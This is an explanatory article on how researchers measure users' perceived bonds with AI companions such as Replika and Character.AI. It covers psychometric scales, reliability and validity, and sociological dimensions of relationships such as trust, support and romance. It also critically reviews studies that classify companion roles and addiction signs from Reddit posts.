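# Measuring users' perceived bonds with AI companions: trust, support, romance, attachment and dependence

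## What a relationship scale is and how it is tested

An AI companion is a chatbot that its user treats as a social partner. Some chatbots are built for this. Replika lets users name a character and choose whether it will be a friend or a romantic partner. It had over 30 million users by August 2024, as Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues report in *Digital Companionship* (2026). Character.AI offers personas that range from fictional characters to mentors and therapists. Many other people use a general assistant such as ChatGPT for company.

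Estimates of how many people have an AI companion depend on how "companion" is defined. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, classed 27% of American adults who use the internet as "AI companion users". It counted anyone who had used a chatbot in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, including amusement. Of these users, 66% had used AI to entertain themselves, 20% had turned to it when lonely and 9% had used it for romantic chat. Only 31%, or about 8% of adult internet users, considered their AI a friend. In the survey's methodology, Rainie and Husser (2026) put the margin of error for the 1,000 companion users at 3.68 points.

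The perceived bond is the relationship as the user reports or describes it, regardless of what happens inside the machine. It can vary in several ways at once, and each of these is called a dimension. Sociologists have proposed ten, including trust, support and romance.

Researchers measure these bonds because they are central to the public argument about AI companions. Some studies report that companions relieve loneliness and help users feel heard, while others link their use to greater loneliness and to reliance that users find hard to control. To try to resolve this disagreement, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, followed Character.AI users for about a year, surveying 1,182 people at the start and 439 of them again at the end. Users with stronger social engagement at follow-up spent less time with other people in person, and those who spent less time with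 people had lower well-being. The estimated effects along this path were small, about −0.02 in standardised units, and two surveys are not enough to establish the direction of cause. More basically, the findings depend on how well the study turned "companionship", "self-disclosure" and "well-being" into numbers.

### From item to score

An item is one question or statement with a fixed set of answers. One item about trust in the survey by Manoli and colleagues is "I am willing to admit my worst mistakes to" the chatbot. Users choose how much they agree, and each answer corresponds to a number.

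A single questionnaire item is a weak basis for a conclusion. In the Elon survey, 59% of companion users agreed that AI gives them the support they need, 36% felt emotionally connected to at least one AI tool, 31% called AI a friend, and 24% would miss it a lot if they could no longer discuss personal matters with it. Any of these figures could be defended as the share of users with a "real" bond.

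A scale reduces the problem by asking each person to respond to several items about the same thing and combining the answers, usually by taking their mean. This partly cancels out the peculiarities of each item's wording and keeps what the items have in common. Items worded in the opposite direction must be reversed first. In a well-being scale, for example, strong agreement with "I feel lonely" has to lower the score.

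Most researchers build on existing scales. To measure how intensively 1,131 people used Character.AI, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) adapted a Facebook-use scale for chatbots in *The Rise of AI Companions*, a different paper from the Elon survey of the same title. Two of the scale's seven items cover the number of chatbots used and the time spent with them per day. The other five cover emotional connection and the place of chatbots in the daily routine. Researchers can use two different statistical tools to help judge whether all seven items belong in a single score, which is not obvious from reading them.

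### Internal consistency and coefficient alpha

The first tool is a measure of internal consistency, or how strongly the items agree with one another. Its raw material is the correlation, a number that is 0 when two sets of answers are unrelated and 1 when they rise and fall in perfect step. The usual summary is coefficient alpha. In its standardised form it needs only two quantities:

α = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

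Here k is the number of items and r is their mean correlation, averaged over all pairs. Take a scale of 5 items with a mean correlation of .40:

α = (5 × .40) / (1 + 4 × .40) = 2.00 / 2.60 = .77

By common rules of thumb .70 is acceptable, .80 good and .90 excellent, so this scale passes. Now take 20 items with a mean correlation of .32:

α = (20 × .32) / (1 + 19 × .32) = 6.40 / 7.08 = .90

The items in the longer scale correlate less with one another, yet alpha has risen from acceptable to excellent, and the only reason is that the scale has more items.

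The mean correlation can also hide large differences between pairs of items. Suppose that ten of the 20 items are about trust and ten are about romance. Items correlate at .60 within each group and at .07 across the groups. There are 90 pairs within the groups and 100 across them, so the mean correlation over all 190 pairs is still .32 and alpha is still .90. But users' totals on the trust items would correlate with their totals on the romance items at only about .11. A researcher who averaged all 20 items would report an excellent alpha for a score that combines two nearly unrelated things.

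A high alpha does not show that a scale's items measure a single trait. Cortina (1993), in *What Is Coefficient Alpha?*, demonstrated this by calculating alpha for hypothetical tests that differed in length, number of unrelated dimensions and mean item correlation. The manual for the statistics program Stata contains an unintended example, an alpha calculation for eight features of cars, including price, headroom, weight and turning circle, which the manual describes as somewhat arbitrarily chosen. The features have a mean correlation of .5251 and an alpha of .8984, even though price and headroom are not plausibly measures of the same trait.

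Software commonly prints both a raw alpha, computed from covariances, and a standardised alpha, computed from correlations. Because it uses covariances, raw alpha depends on how widely the answers to each item spread. *The Relationship Between Unstandardized and Standardized Alpha* discusses the temptation to report whichever is larger. Some studies instead report omega, which does not assume that every item reflects the underlying quantity equally well. In its ordinary form, omega still assumes that there is only one such quantity.

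### Looking for factors, and testing them

Researchers use the second tool, factor analysis, to find out how many things a set of items measures. A factor is an unobserved quantity that they infer from items that rise and fall together. For example, users who would confess a mistake to their chatbot might also tend to take comfort in it and believe that it means them well. A single factor behind all three answers would explain that pattern more simply than coincidence would.

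In exploratory factor analysis, the researcher starts without a fixed structure in mind and looks for a small number of factors that could have produced the correlations among all the items. Each item has a loading on each factor, which measures how closely the two are related. When the factors are uncorrelated, the squared loading is the share of the item's variation that the factor accounts for, so a loading of .30 corresponds to 9% of the variation. Scale developers usually discard items with loadings below .30 and prefer loadings of .40 or more. They also discard items that load on two factors at once. A common minimum sample is 200 to 300 people, because factors found in smaller samples tend not to reappear in the next study.

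A structure found this way is a hypothesis. The data that suggested it cannot seriously test it, because some of the pattern will be due to who happened to answer. Researchers therefore test it with confirmatory factor analysis, preferably on new respondents. They specify in advance which items belong to which factor, normally set every other loading to zero, and calculate the correlations this model implies. They then measure how far these are from the observed correlations.

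There is a formal test of exact fit, the chi-square test, but in large samples it rejects models over trivial discrepancies. Papers therefore report other figures with it, most often two:

- The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how much better the stated model does than a baseline in which no item is related to any other. It runs from 0 to 1, and researchers usually want .95 or more.
- The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures the remaining misfit, with a penalty for models that buy their fit by adding complexity. Here lower is better. Many researchers want .06 or less, and a value above .10 signals a poor model.

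Both cut-offs are conventions, and a model can meet them while a different model fits just as well, so the most informative analyses compare competing models. Zhang and colleagues did this with their seven intensity items. A model with two factors, one for behaviour and one for attitude, fitted significantly better than a model with one. But the improvement was small, and the two factors correlated at .88, so users high on one were nearly always high on the other. The researchers kept a single score, with an alpha of .86, after checking that their results were the same either way. That choice is defensible for their purpose, but their "intensity" score mixes hours of use with emotional connection, so readers cannot use it to learn about either one separately.

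### Whether the score means what its name says

A scale can have a high alpha and a clean factor structure and still measure the wrong thing. For example, twelve items labeled "trust" might all measure general enthusiasm for technology. Validity is the extent to which a scale measures what it is meant to measure, and evidence for it comes from outside the scale.

Convergent validity is evidence that a score correlates with other measures of the same or a closely related thing. For example, a new scale of emotional trust in chatbots should correlate fairly well with an established one. Discriminant validity is evidence that two scores meant to measure different things actually do. If a "love" score and an "attachment" score rank users in almost the same order, they are measuring the same thing under different names. Formal tests are used to judge whether a correlation is too high, and they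 have to account for random error in both scores, which makes the scores look more distinct than they are.

In a known-groups comparison, the researcher picks groups that should differ and checks whether their scores do. Manoli and colleagues' survey of 101 Replika users and 101 ChatGPT users could be used for such a comparison. All of the participants had used their chatbot for more than three hours a week over at least a month.

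| Average rating | Replika users | ChatGPT users |
|---|---|---|
| Love | 6.61 | 2.44 |
| Affective trust (based on the relationship) | 5.74 | 4.03 |
| Cognitive trust (based on performance) | 4.56 | 4.49 |

People who chose a companion app report far more love and more relationship-based trust, as expected if the ratings are valid. This alone would be weak evidence, because Replika users were also more positive about AI in general, and a scale that measured only enthusiasm would separate the groups too. The comparison is more persuasive because enthusiasm should also have raised cognitive trust, and the two groups hardly differ on it (third row). However, the comparison cannot show how much of the gap in love comes from the bond and how much from other differences between the groups. Replika users were on average more than seven years older, had less education and were more inclined to see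 human qualities in machines.

Test-retest stability is simpler in principle. The same people fill in the same scale twice, and the two sets of scores should correlate highly. The interval has to be short enough that the bond itself has not changed, which is a real constraint with AI companions. In the year-long study by Zhang and colleagues, 108 of the 439 people who came back had stopped using chatbots altogether. Interaction intensity at the start predicted intensity a year later with a standardised coefficient of 0.43, but this figure reflects both error in the scale and real change in people's lives. The question about companionship also changed between surveys. In the first, users chose one main purpose from four, and in the second, they rated each purpose separately. The researchers list this as a limitation, since the new wording may account for a change in the answers.

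All of these checks apply within one population and one kind of partner. Measurement invariance is the separate question of whether a score of 5 for a chatbot means the same as a 5 for a friend.

### Rating, describing and coding

Researchers can learn about a bond in three ways. They can ask users to rate it on a questionnaire scale, ask them to describe it in their own words, or code what they wrote during the relationship, such as their chats.

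Ratings are easy to collect and compare, but they limit users to answers the researcher chose in advance, while descriptions let users answer in their own words. After asking whether AI was a friend, the Imagining the Digital Future Center invited respondents to explain. One wrote that AI is "just a tool" and, in the next sentence, "It is my companion but I wouldn't say 'friend.'" Another insisted that AI has no thoughts or feelings, then reported relying on it for a social life because poor health had left the writer isolated. A single friendship rating would leave out these details. Because the question was optional, the replies show the range of bonds but are weak evidence of how common each kind is.

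Interviews go further in the same direction. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients' Use of AI* (Hudon, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) gives psychiatrists a guide for talking with patients about chatbots, with attachment as one of its five topics. The paper states that the guide is not a psychometric scale. Its topics overlap on purpose, which suits a conversation but would be a defect in a set of scores. People may misremember whether they are giving ratings or descriptions, a weakness that *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) raises about studies of users' subjective impressions.

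Coding the chats avoids relying on users' memory. A person or a language model reads each text and assigns it to a category, and the researcher then has to show that different readers would choose the same one. Raw agreement overstates reliability because some of it happens by chance. Two people who each label 90% of texts "not romantic" at random will agree 82% of the time. Kappa, the usual statistic, corrects for chance agreement, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Another problem is that a love scene in a chat log may be fiction. On Character.AI, where role-play is a large part of the appeal, a user can write one without feeling anything for the chatbot.

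Zhang and colleagues used all three approaches in one study and got widely different results. This is poor convergent evidence for one underlying thing called "companionship use". When users had to name one main reason for using chatbots, 11.8% chose companionship. When they described the relationship freely, 51.0% used words such as "friend" or "romantic partner". A language model classified these descriptions, and a check of 50 cases against three human readers gave a kappa of .87. Of the 237 users who donated chat histories, 92.9% had at least one conversation that the model classed as companionship. That threshold was easy to meet, since donors supplied about 20 sessions each and chose which ones to share. Still, nearly half of the users who had not picked companionship as their main reason described the chatbot in companionship terms.

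Some of the findings depend on how companionship use was measured. Companionship use was associated with lower well-being on all three measures. Users with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to choose companionship as their main reason for use, but this link was not statistically significant in the free descriptions and was absent in the chats. The finding that companionship use was associated with even lower well-being among the heaviest users is based only on the forced-choice question.

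## How sociology divides a relationship into dimensions

For decades, researchers who studied social networks described the tie between two people mainly by its strength. The usual definition comes from Granovetter's *The Strength of Weak Ties* (1973), which treats strength as a combination of four things: the time two people give to each other, the emotional intensity of the tie, its intimacy (mutual confiding), and the services they do for each other. Granovetter expected the four to be closely correlated but not identical. He left their measurement and weights to later research because his argument needed only a rough sorting of ties into strong, weak and absent.

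That argument concerned how information travels. If Anna is close to both Ben and Carla, Ben and Carla will probably get to know each other, so close friends tend to have friends in common. A rumour passed only between close friends keeps reaching people who have already heard it, while weak ties to acquaintances carry it into new circles. Whether Ben is Anna's brother or her husband hardly matters for this argument, because it depends on how close they are and not on the kind of relationship they have.

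Deri, Rappaz and colleagues (2018) point out in *Coloring in the Links* that relationships with a parent and a romantic partner can be equally close and still be very different. A woman who talks to her mother and her husband every day, confides in both and would do anything for either has two ties of about the same strength. Similarly, a user who spends two hours a day with a chatbot boyfriend and another who spends as long with a chatbot therapist could get the same strength score, even though their relationships with the chatbots are different.

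Granovetter also assumed in a footnote that ties are positive and symmetric. This excludes ties between enemies and one-sided ties such as a fan's devotion to a singer.

Researchers have often measured even less than Granovetter's four ingredients. Pahl and Spencer (2003), in *Personal Communities*, complain that network studies, including his, used frequency of contact as a stand-in for strength, and that other people then wrote about "weak" ties as if the studies had established their weakness directly. The textbook chapter *Tie Strength* also warns against confusing strength with things that tend to accompany it, such as similarity. Close friends are often alike, but two very similar people may barely know each other.

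### Kinds of support and types of friend

Ties differ in what they provide as well as in strength. In *Different Strokes from Different Folks* (2021), a reprint of their 1990 article, Wellman and Wortley used interviews with 29 people in Toronto to distinguish five kinds of support: emotional aid, small services such as lending household items, large services such as child care or health care, financial aid, and companionship. Most ties were specialised. Parents gave money but rarely companionship, while friends did the opposite. Both can be strong ties, so someone deciding whom to ask for a loan could not rely on a strength score.

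In a mailing-list message titled *Differentiated Support in the Internet Age*, Wellman (2010) wondered how this would change online, where emotional support is easier to give than material aid. A chatbot is an extreme case, since it can console its user but cannot give material aid.

Pahl and Spencer studied friendship through 60 interviews in England and Wales, each lasting between an hour and a half and three hours. Before the interview, each participant listed up to 20 people who were important to them. They then placed the names on a map of concentric circles and explained what each person meant to them. In their 2006 book *Rethinking Friendship*, Spencer and Pahl describe eight types of friend:

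- associates, who share an activity or hobby
- useful contacts, who share information and advice, usually about work
- favour friends, who give practical help
- fun friends, who meet mainly to enjoy themselves
- helpmates, who combine practical help with company
- comforters, who give deep emotional support
- confidants, who hear personal secrets
- soulmates, who do most of these things at once

Each type combines several qualities, and the interviews gave good reason to measure those qualities separately. In a later paper, *Family, Friends and Personal Communities* (2010), Pahl and Spencer quote their own finding that friends may be "fun but unreliable, trustworthy but dull". If a friend can be fun without being trustworthy, or trustworthy without being fun, the two qualities need separate scores. Separate scores can also describe friends who fall between types, such as a fun friend who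 sometimes lends money.

The maps also showed that people's ratings of closeness can reflect how close they think they ought to feel. When they looked over their finished maps, some participants realised that they had put relatives in the centre because they thought family belonged there, and moved them outwards. Others kept "duty" family in the centre because they were happy with that rule. Users of AI companions may instead understate a bond if they expect others to find it embarrassing.

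### Rules and perceived dimensions

In 1992 the anthropologist Alan Page Fiske proposed that people everywhere use four relational models, each with its own rules, to coordinate their dealings with one another. In communal sharing, people treat what they have as common and take what they need. In authority ranking, those higher up direct and protect those below them. In equality matching, people keep things even by taking turns or returning favours. In market pricing, they go by ratios, such as prices and wages.

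People can use several of these models in a single relationship. Flatmates might share milk freely, take turns cleaning the bathroom and divide the rent by room size. The models describe how people coordinate but not how they feel about each other, so two friends who always split the bill exactly may adore each other or be close to falling out.

*Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann et al., 2025) describes relationships by four functions: care, transaction, hierarchy and mating. Hierarchy corresponds to Fiske's authority ranking. In earlier studies, Earp and others asked Americans which functions different types of relationship ought to serve. These expectations predicted moral judgments about behaviour in those relationships better than social closeness, genetic relatedness or interdependence did. This is good evidence that the kind of relationship matters as well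 as its strength. But the expectations are about roles, such as "boss" or "friend", so we can learn little from them about how a given employee sees her own boss.

Wish, Deutsch and Kaplan (1976), in *Perceived Dimensions of Interpersonal Relations*, tried to find out which differences between relationships people notice. Their method, multidimensional scaling, starts from judgments of how alike relationships are. If people see husband and wife as similar to close friends and unlike supervisor and employee, the method places the first two relationships near each other and the third far away. The researchers then look for a small number of axes that reproduce these distances, and name each axis after seeing which relationships lie at its two ends.

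They found four dimensions:

- cooperative and friendly versus competitive and hostile
- equal versus unequal
- intense versus superficial
- socioemotional and informal versus task-oriented and formal

In a companion paper, Wish reported the same four dimensions from three tasks. Eighty-seven people judged 25 kinds of relationship by rating how similar pairs were, picking out those with something in common, and rating each one on scales between two opposites. This agreement across tasks makes the dimensions less likely to be a by-product of one way of asking, though the same people did all three.

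The number four is less certain, because how many dimensions researchers find depends partly on what they ask people to compare. The psychologist Michael Argyle describes a 1977 study in which Wish and Kaplan combined eight role relationships with eight kinds of social event and found six dimensions. Friendliness and cooperation, which had previously shared one dimension, were separate but still correlated.

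Tie strength closely resembles one of the four dimensions, intense versus superficial, and the other three cover much of what it leaves out. But none of the four measures romance, so a happy marriage and a close friendship would probably both count as friendly, equal, intense and informal.

### How Deri and colleagues arrived at ten dimensions

Deri and colleagues wanted a list covering both what scholars had studied and what ordinary people notice. For the scholarly half, they began with well-known works in sociology and social psychology, followed citations in both directions and searched titles in Google Scholar. They grouped the works by theme, asked five outside experts what was missing, and dropped papers that only added detail to a more influential one. This left 19 works, which they sorted under eight headings: similarity, support, trust, power, knowledge, identity, status and romance.

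The four authors agreed unanimously on these groupings, so another team could have chosen different ones. Fiske's four models are not among the 19 works, and the paper does not cite the scaling studies by Wish and his colleagues, although they were an earlier attempt to derive dimensions from people's own judgments.

For the other half, the researchers recruited 100 people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person listed up to three words that best described their relationships and up to three for what mattered most in them. They also gave two words for each of their relationships with friends, romantic partners, coworkers and parents. This produced 1,352 words, which the researchers reduced to 220 by removing repetitions.

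A new group of 100 people rated all 220 words, from 1 to 5, for how well each described relationships in general. Deri and colleagues then correlated the ratings for every pair of words. People who rated "openness" highly, for example, tended to rate "patience" highly too, even though the words have different meanings. The researchers took this as a sign that people associate the two. They then split the words into two groups, each made up of words with similar patterns of correlation, and kept splitting the groups until further splits stopped making them more coherent.

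The first split separated positive words from negative ones. The positive words formed five groups: romance, support, trust, status and fun. The negative words formed seven. Five of these described a lack of the same qualities, with words such as "unloving", "untrustworthy" and "boring". The other two were power and conflict. The researchers paired each positive group with its negative counterpart, which reduced the 12 groups to seven dimensions.

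Five of the seven (support, trust, romance, status and power) were already on the list from the literature. Fun and conflict were new. Similarity, identity and knowledge did not appear in the survey, but the researchers kept them because of the literature. The researchers suggest that these three are the hardest to put into words. These dimensions may instead matter less to people than to sociologists, and we can't tell from the survey which explanation is right.

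A more serious limitation of the clustering is that people rated relationships in general, so the correlations describe differences between people, not between relationships. If words for trust and words for support had correlated highly, that would mean that people who see relationships as trusting also tend to see them as supportive. It would not show whether a particular friend who scores high on trust also scores high on support. Researchers need ratings of specific relationships to find that out.

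The raters also worked quickly, taking a median of 8.3 minutes for all 220 words, or a little over two seconds per word. Still, the correlations between words were fairly stable. When the researchers divided the raters by gender, age or race, the correlations in one half agreed with those in the other at .72 to .79.

### What the ten dimensions mean

Deri and colleagues formally defined only the eight dimensions from the literature. The definitions below follow theirs for those eight, and the wording for fun and conflict draws on the groups of words in their survey.

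| Dimension | Meaning | Example | Found in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Exchange of information, in one direction or both | A mathematics professor and her students | Literature |
| Power | One party has more resources, or can influence the other whether or not the other is willing | A boss and an employee | Both |
| Status (respect) | One party looks up to the other | A law clerk's regard for a judge | Both |
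| Trust | One party willingly lets their own fortunes depend on the other | Handing over money to someone who will decide how much to give back | Both |
| Support | One or both parties give emotional aid, practical aid or company | A friend who helps regularly during an illness | Both |
| Romance | Sexual interest, or a wish to be long-term partners | A couple who are dating | Both |
| Similarity | The two parties have a similar station in life | Two people of the same age who earn the same in one industry | Literature |
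| Identity | A shared sense of belonging to a group that matters to both | Lifelong fans of the same team | Literature |
| Fun | Laughter, joy and humour | Friends who meet to play cards | Survey |
| Conflict | Hostility or hatred | Neighbours in a long feud | Survey |

Some of these dimensions are easy to confuse. An outsider could check whether two people are similar, but identity depends on what the two people feel. Two members of the same ethnic minority are probably alike in several ways, but they are high on identity only if belonging to that group is part of how they see themselves. People can have power over others with or without their consent, but they have status only if others grant it. An employee can obey a boss she does not respect and admire a colleague who cannot give her orders. Trust is a willingness to depend on someone, while support is the help that person gives. A patient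 may trust a surgeon completely without getting any comfort from him.

The definitions have also changed since 2018. *Ten Social Dimensions of Conversations and Relationships* (Choi, Aiello and colleagues, 2020) used the same ten names to label text but defined them differently. Similarity became "shared interests, motivations or outlooks", which a user could plausibly find in a chatbot, unlike a similar age and salary. Conflict became "contrast or diverging views", so a friendly disagreement about a film would now count. Two studies that report scores for "similarity" or "conflict" may therefore be measuring different things.

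Choi and colleagues also list popular keywords for all ten dimensions and credit them to the 2018 survey. These include "alike" for similarity, "community" for identity and "teaching" for knowledge. But Deri and colleagues state that their survey produced no words for those three. Ordinary people's descriptions therefore supported only seven of the ten dimensions, though someone who read only the later paper would think they supported all ten.

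The limits of the support dimension are also unclear. The 2018 definition includes small favours, financial aid and companionship. Yet when Deri and colleagues compared their list with Wellman and Wortley's five kinds of support, they matched only emotional aid to their support dimension. They put large services under trust, divided companionship between knowledge and identity, and found no place for small services or financial aid. A questionnaire writer would have to decide whether an item about keeping someone company belongs under support, fun or neither.

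The longer list adds power, status, romance and conflict, which have no counterpart in Wellman and Wortley's kinds of support or in Spencer and Pahl's types of friend. Romance and conflict are especially hard to leave out of an account of AI companions, because some users describe love affairs or quarrels with them.

### The test on a social network for readers

To test whether the dimensions were useful, Deri and colleagues tried to predict which members of aNobii, a social network for book lovers, had written to each other. Their 2012 data covered about 80,000 members and 575,000 links. A link meant that one member had posted at least one message on another's profile.

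The baseline used only the structure of the network. If Anna has written to 20 people and five of them have written to Ben, her overlap with Ben is 5/20, or .25. The higher the overlap, the more likely Anna has also written to Ben. The formula is based on Granovetter's reasoning about shared friends, and in earlier work on aNobii it had predicted links better than any other structural measure.

The alternative replaced the single overlap figure with separate counts for each kind of tie Anna had with the five shared contacts. The researchers labelled each link with the one dimension whose survey words had the most matches in the link's messages. Anna might then know two of the contacts she shares with Ben through "support" ties, two through "trust" and one through "respect". The method used only seven dimensions because the survey had supplied no words for similarity, identity or knowledge.

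The researchers then trained a classifier on 100,000 linked pairs and 100,000 unlinked pairs who had a contact in common. They evaluated it mainly by AUC, the probability that it scores a random linked pair above a random unlinked one, which is .5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. The AUC was .755 for the structural baseline, .803 for the dimensions and .841 for the two together. Precision, the share of predicted links that were real, was highest with the dimensions alone, at .800, compared with .783 for both together and .749 for the baseline.

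So the dimensions added information that the overlap figure lacked, but it is unclear how much of that information concerned the kind of tie. The counts also reflect how many contacts two people share, which a proportion such as .25 does not. Deri and colleagues could have separated the two effects by rerunning the test with random labels on the links, but they report no such check.

The word matching is crude, as the researchers acknowledge. A message that calls a novel "honest" would count towards trust between the two readers, and a link with only one label cannot be both supportive and fun, although dimensions are meant to capture mixed relationships. The classifier relied mostly on support (.32 of the total importance), respect (.29), trust (.18) and fun (.12), with .03 each for power, romance and conflict. Because people use the site to discuss books, these figures are weak evidence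 of how much romance or conflict matters elsewhere.

Most importantly, nobody asked aNobii members how they saw their relationships. The test showed that certain words help predict who writes to whom, but it did not show that the seven labels matched how people perceived their bonds.

### A list of dimensions is not yet a questionnaire

The survey's 200 respondents were 81% white and came from Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States. Deri and colleagues caution against generalising to other cultures. They also note that asking about parents, partners, friends and coworkers may have tilted the answers towards strong ties. The survey did not ask about chatbots, so it cannot show whether people would use the same words to describe their relationships with them, or whether a bond with an AI has an important quality missing from the list.

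The larger gap for measuring perceived bonds is that the 2018 study produced definitions and groups of words, but no validated scale with several items for each dimension. The 220 words would be a reasonable source of items for seven of the dimensions. Researchers would have to develop items for the other three from the literature.

The researchers built a website, tinghy.org, to collect judgments of specific relationships. In one of its games, players log in with their Twitter account and see ten people they follow, one at a time, mostly those they seem to have the strongest ties with. For each person, the player picks one to three of the ten dimensions. By the time of Choi and colleagues' paper, 684 players had labelled 5,217 ties.

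This improves on the survey, because players describe people they know rather than relationships in general. But each dimension gets a single yes or no, so researchers can't calculate internal consistency or tell mild trust from deep trust. Players can also pick only three dimensions, so they may have to leave out some that apply. A player who is shown his wife might pick romance, support and fun, and have no choice left for trust. He may still trust her, so a researcher who treated the missing label as a zero would find trust and romance more separate than they are.

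## Reading the ten dimensions from what users write

The tinghy game records how its players see their own relationships. Far more people write about their relationships unprompted, so several teams have tried to identify the ten dimensions from text. In the older method, human readers label a sample of sentences with the dimensions they see, and a program is trained on those labels. In the newer method, a language model labels the text using the definitions of the dimensions, and human readers check a sample of its labels. Both methods capture what a reader sees in the text, which may differ from how the writer sees the bond.

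### Training a program on labelled sentences

Choi and colleagues built a program of the older kind in 2020. They took 7,855 sentences from random Reddit comments, 400 from film scripts and 436 from emails of the energy company Enron. Each sentence had 6 to 20 words and at least one pronoun such as "I" or "you", to favour sentences from conversations. Three paid annotators read each sentence and ticked every dimension they thought it conveyed.

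The annotators agreed on one dimension for 53% of the sentences and on two or more for 6%, but reached no consensus on the other 41%. The researchers found that the sentences without a consensus were mostly opinions and trivia, such as a remark that the writer's chinchilla attacks the vacuum cleaner. Chats with an AI companion presumably contain plenty of small talk too, so a missing label is only weak evidence that the relationship lacks that dimension.

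Agreement between the annotators was moderate, at .45 on a version of kappa that allows several labels per text. This probably overstates their agreement, because Choi and colleagues calculated it on test sentences adapted from the examples in the instructions. They also showed annotators the correct answer after each mistake and excluded those who got 40% or more of the test sentences wrong.

The researchers then trained a separate yes-or-no classifier for each dimension. Of the four methods they tried, two neural networks did best: LSTM, which processes a sentence one word at a time, and BERT, which processes the whole sentence at once. LSTM's AUC, the ranking measure also used in the aNobii test, ranged from .75 for identity to .98 for romance, with .77 for trust and .83 for support.

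Romance was easy to detect even though the training data contained few examples, because people tend to express it in similar words. Simple sentiment word lists alone reached an AUC above .85. Relying on these words is a drawback with AI companions, because romantic role-play contains them too.

The test also left out the hardest cases. A sentence counted as an example of trust, for instance, if at least two annotators had ticked trust, and as a counterexample if none had, so sentences with a single tick were excluded. The AUC of .98 for romance therefore describes performance on sentences where human readers had little doubt.

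The classifiers also do not detect direction. A sentence labelled "support" may offer comfort or thank someone for it, so a researcher could not tell from the label whether the user was comforting the chatbot or being comforted by it.

Choi and colleagues tested the Reddit-trained classifiers on the other two sources. On film dialogue, which is the closest of the three sources to role-play with a chatbot, the classifiers for knowledge, status, fun and conflict kept all or nearly all of their accuracy, but those for the other dimensions, including support, trust and romance, did not.

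The tinghy labels allowed a more direct test, because they came from people describing their own ties. The researchers had English-language tweets for 1,772 of these relationships. For each one, they ran the classifiers on the messages between the two people and compared the most frequent dimension with the first one the player had picked. Accuracy rose with the number of messages and levelled off at about 20. Among pairs with at least 20 messages, the AUC was above .8 for conflict and status and above .7 for power, support and romance. Trust was not among the dimensions the classifiers predicted best.

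This is good evidence that text contains some information about how people perceive a bond. But the evidence comes from people who write to each other in public, and inferring the bond requires a fair number of messages per relationship. A single post about a chatbot provides much less text.

### Companion roles on Reddit

In *Frictionless Love*, Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used the newer method to apply the ten dimensions to AI companions. They collected 248,830 posts, written up to October 2025, from seven Reddit communities. About 62% came from a forum for Replika users and 28% from one for Character.AI users. Because the Character.AI forum was so large, they kept only its posts with a popularity score above 25, which favours posts that other members found striking or funny.

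The researchers used LLaMA-3.3, a language model from Meta, to search the posts for interactions, meaning passages where a person expressed a need and the AI companion responded. It found 8,207 interactions. Some posts contained more than one, so at least 96.7% of the posts contributed nothing to the results.

For each interaction, the model completed the sentence "AI is like [role] because [reason]". A clustering program sorted the reasons into 18 groups, which the researchers merged by hand into ten roles. The model also labelled each interaction with whichever of the ten dimensions and six signs of behavioural addiction applied. It labelled 73% of all interactions as showing support. The table gives the other main figures that Agarwal and colleagues highlight, as percentages of each role's interactions.

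| Companion's role | Share of all interactions | Dimensions | Addiction signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | 36% | – | Life disruption 17% |
| Romantic partner | 31% | Romance 30% | Mood modification 38%, preoccupation 29%, escalating use 15% |
| Coach | 13% | Knowledge 40% | Life disruption 25% |
| Guardian | About 5% | Power 10% | Life disruption 19% |
| Therapist | 5% | Knowledge 30% | – |
| Artist | 5% | Fun 16% | – |
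| Twin | 1.9% | Identity 19% | – |
| Soulmate | 1.8% | Romance 34%, identity 13% | Preoccupation 32% |
| Philosopher | 0.8% | Knowledge 49% | – |
| Caretaker | 0.7% | – | – |

The pattern is plausible, but several features of the method helped to produce it. The model was instructed to extract exchanges in which the AI "adapts to and supports" the user's needs. A collection of such exchanges will contain a lot of support, whatever the rest of the relationship is like, so the 73% doesn't measure the share of companion use that is supportive.

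The roles and dimensions are not independent observations either, because the model produced both in response to a single prompt. It had already written, for example, "AI is like a boyfriend because it replies with affectionate messages" when it labeled the same passage for romance. This made some association between romantic roles and the romance label almost certain. Yet the association is surprisingly weak, with no romance label on 70% of the interactions with romantic partners. Couples do talk about other things, but the model may also have missed some romance.

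The percentages for the rarer roles are based on few interactions. Soulmates account for about 144 interactions and philosophers for about 67, so the philosophers' 49% for knowledge comes from roughly 33 passages. With numbers this small, the difference between soulmates (34%) and romantic partners (30%) on romance could easily be due to chance.

Some of the prompt's examples also make it unclear whether the labels describe the user's view or the companion's. The prompt defines trust as the user's willingness to rely on the companion, but its example is a companion's promise to be "always just a whisper away", which doesn't show whether the user believed it.

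### How well the model's labels were checked

To validate the dimension labels, Agarwal and colleagues drew a random sample of 40 interactions. Three of six annotators, all with master's degrees in computer science or psychology, labelled each interaction. Their agreement was .78 on Fleiss' kappa, which extends kappa to more than two raters. The model's accuracy against the human labels was also .78.

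Forty interactions are enough for a rough overall figure, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points if each interaction counts once, but far too few to check ten dimensions separately. If power or identity appeared in only two or three of the 40, the validation could not show whether the model detects it. A single kappa also doesn't show whether the annotators agreed as much about trust as about support.

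The accuracy figure of .78 is also unclear, because the paper does not state how interactions with several labels were scored. It is a strong result if it is the share of interactions for which the model got the whole set of labels right, but a weak one if it is the share of correct yes-or-no decisions about individual labels. For an interaction with two of the ten labels, a model that assigned no labels would get eight of the ten decisions right, an accuracy of .80.

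The other steps scored higher in validation. Annotators confirmed nearly all the extracted passages as interactions (kappa .89, accuracy .96) and nearly all the roles (kappa .83, accuracy .94). But in both cases they judged whether the model's answer was acceptable, which is easier than producing their own.

### Signs of addiction in the same posts

The six addiction signs come from a model by the psychologist Mark Griffiths. They are preoccupation with the activity, using it to change one's mood, needing more and more of it, distress when it stops, harm to the rest of life, and relapse after trying to quit. Agarwal and colleagues rename the third sign "attachment to chatbot", but it means escalating use, not the search for comfort and security that psychologists usually call attachment.

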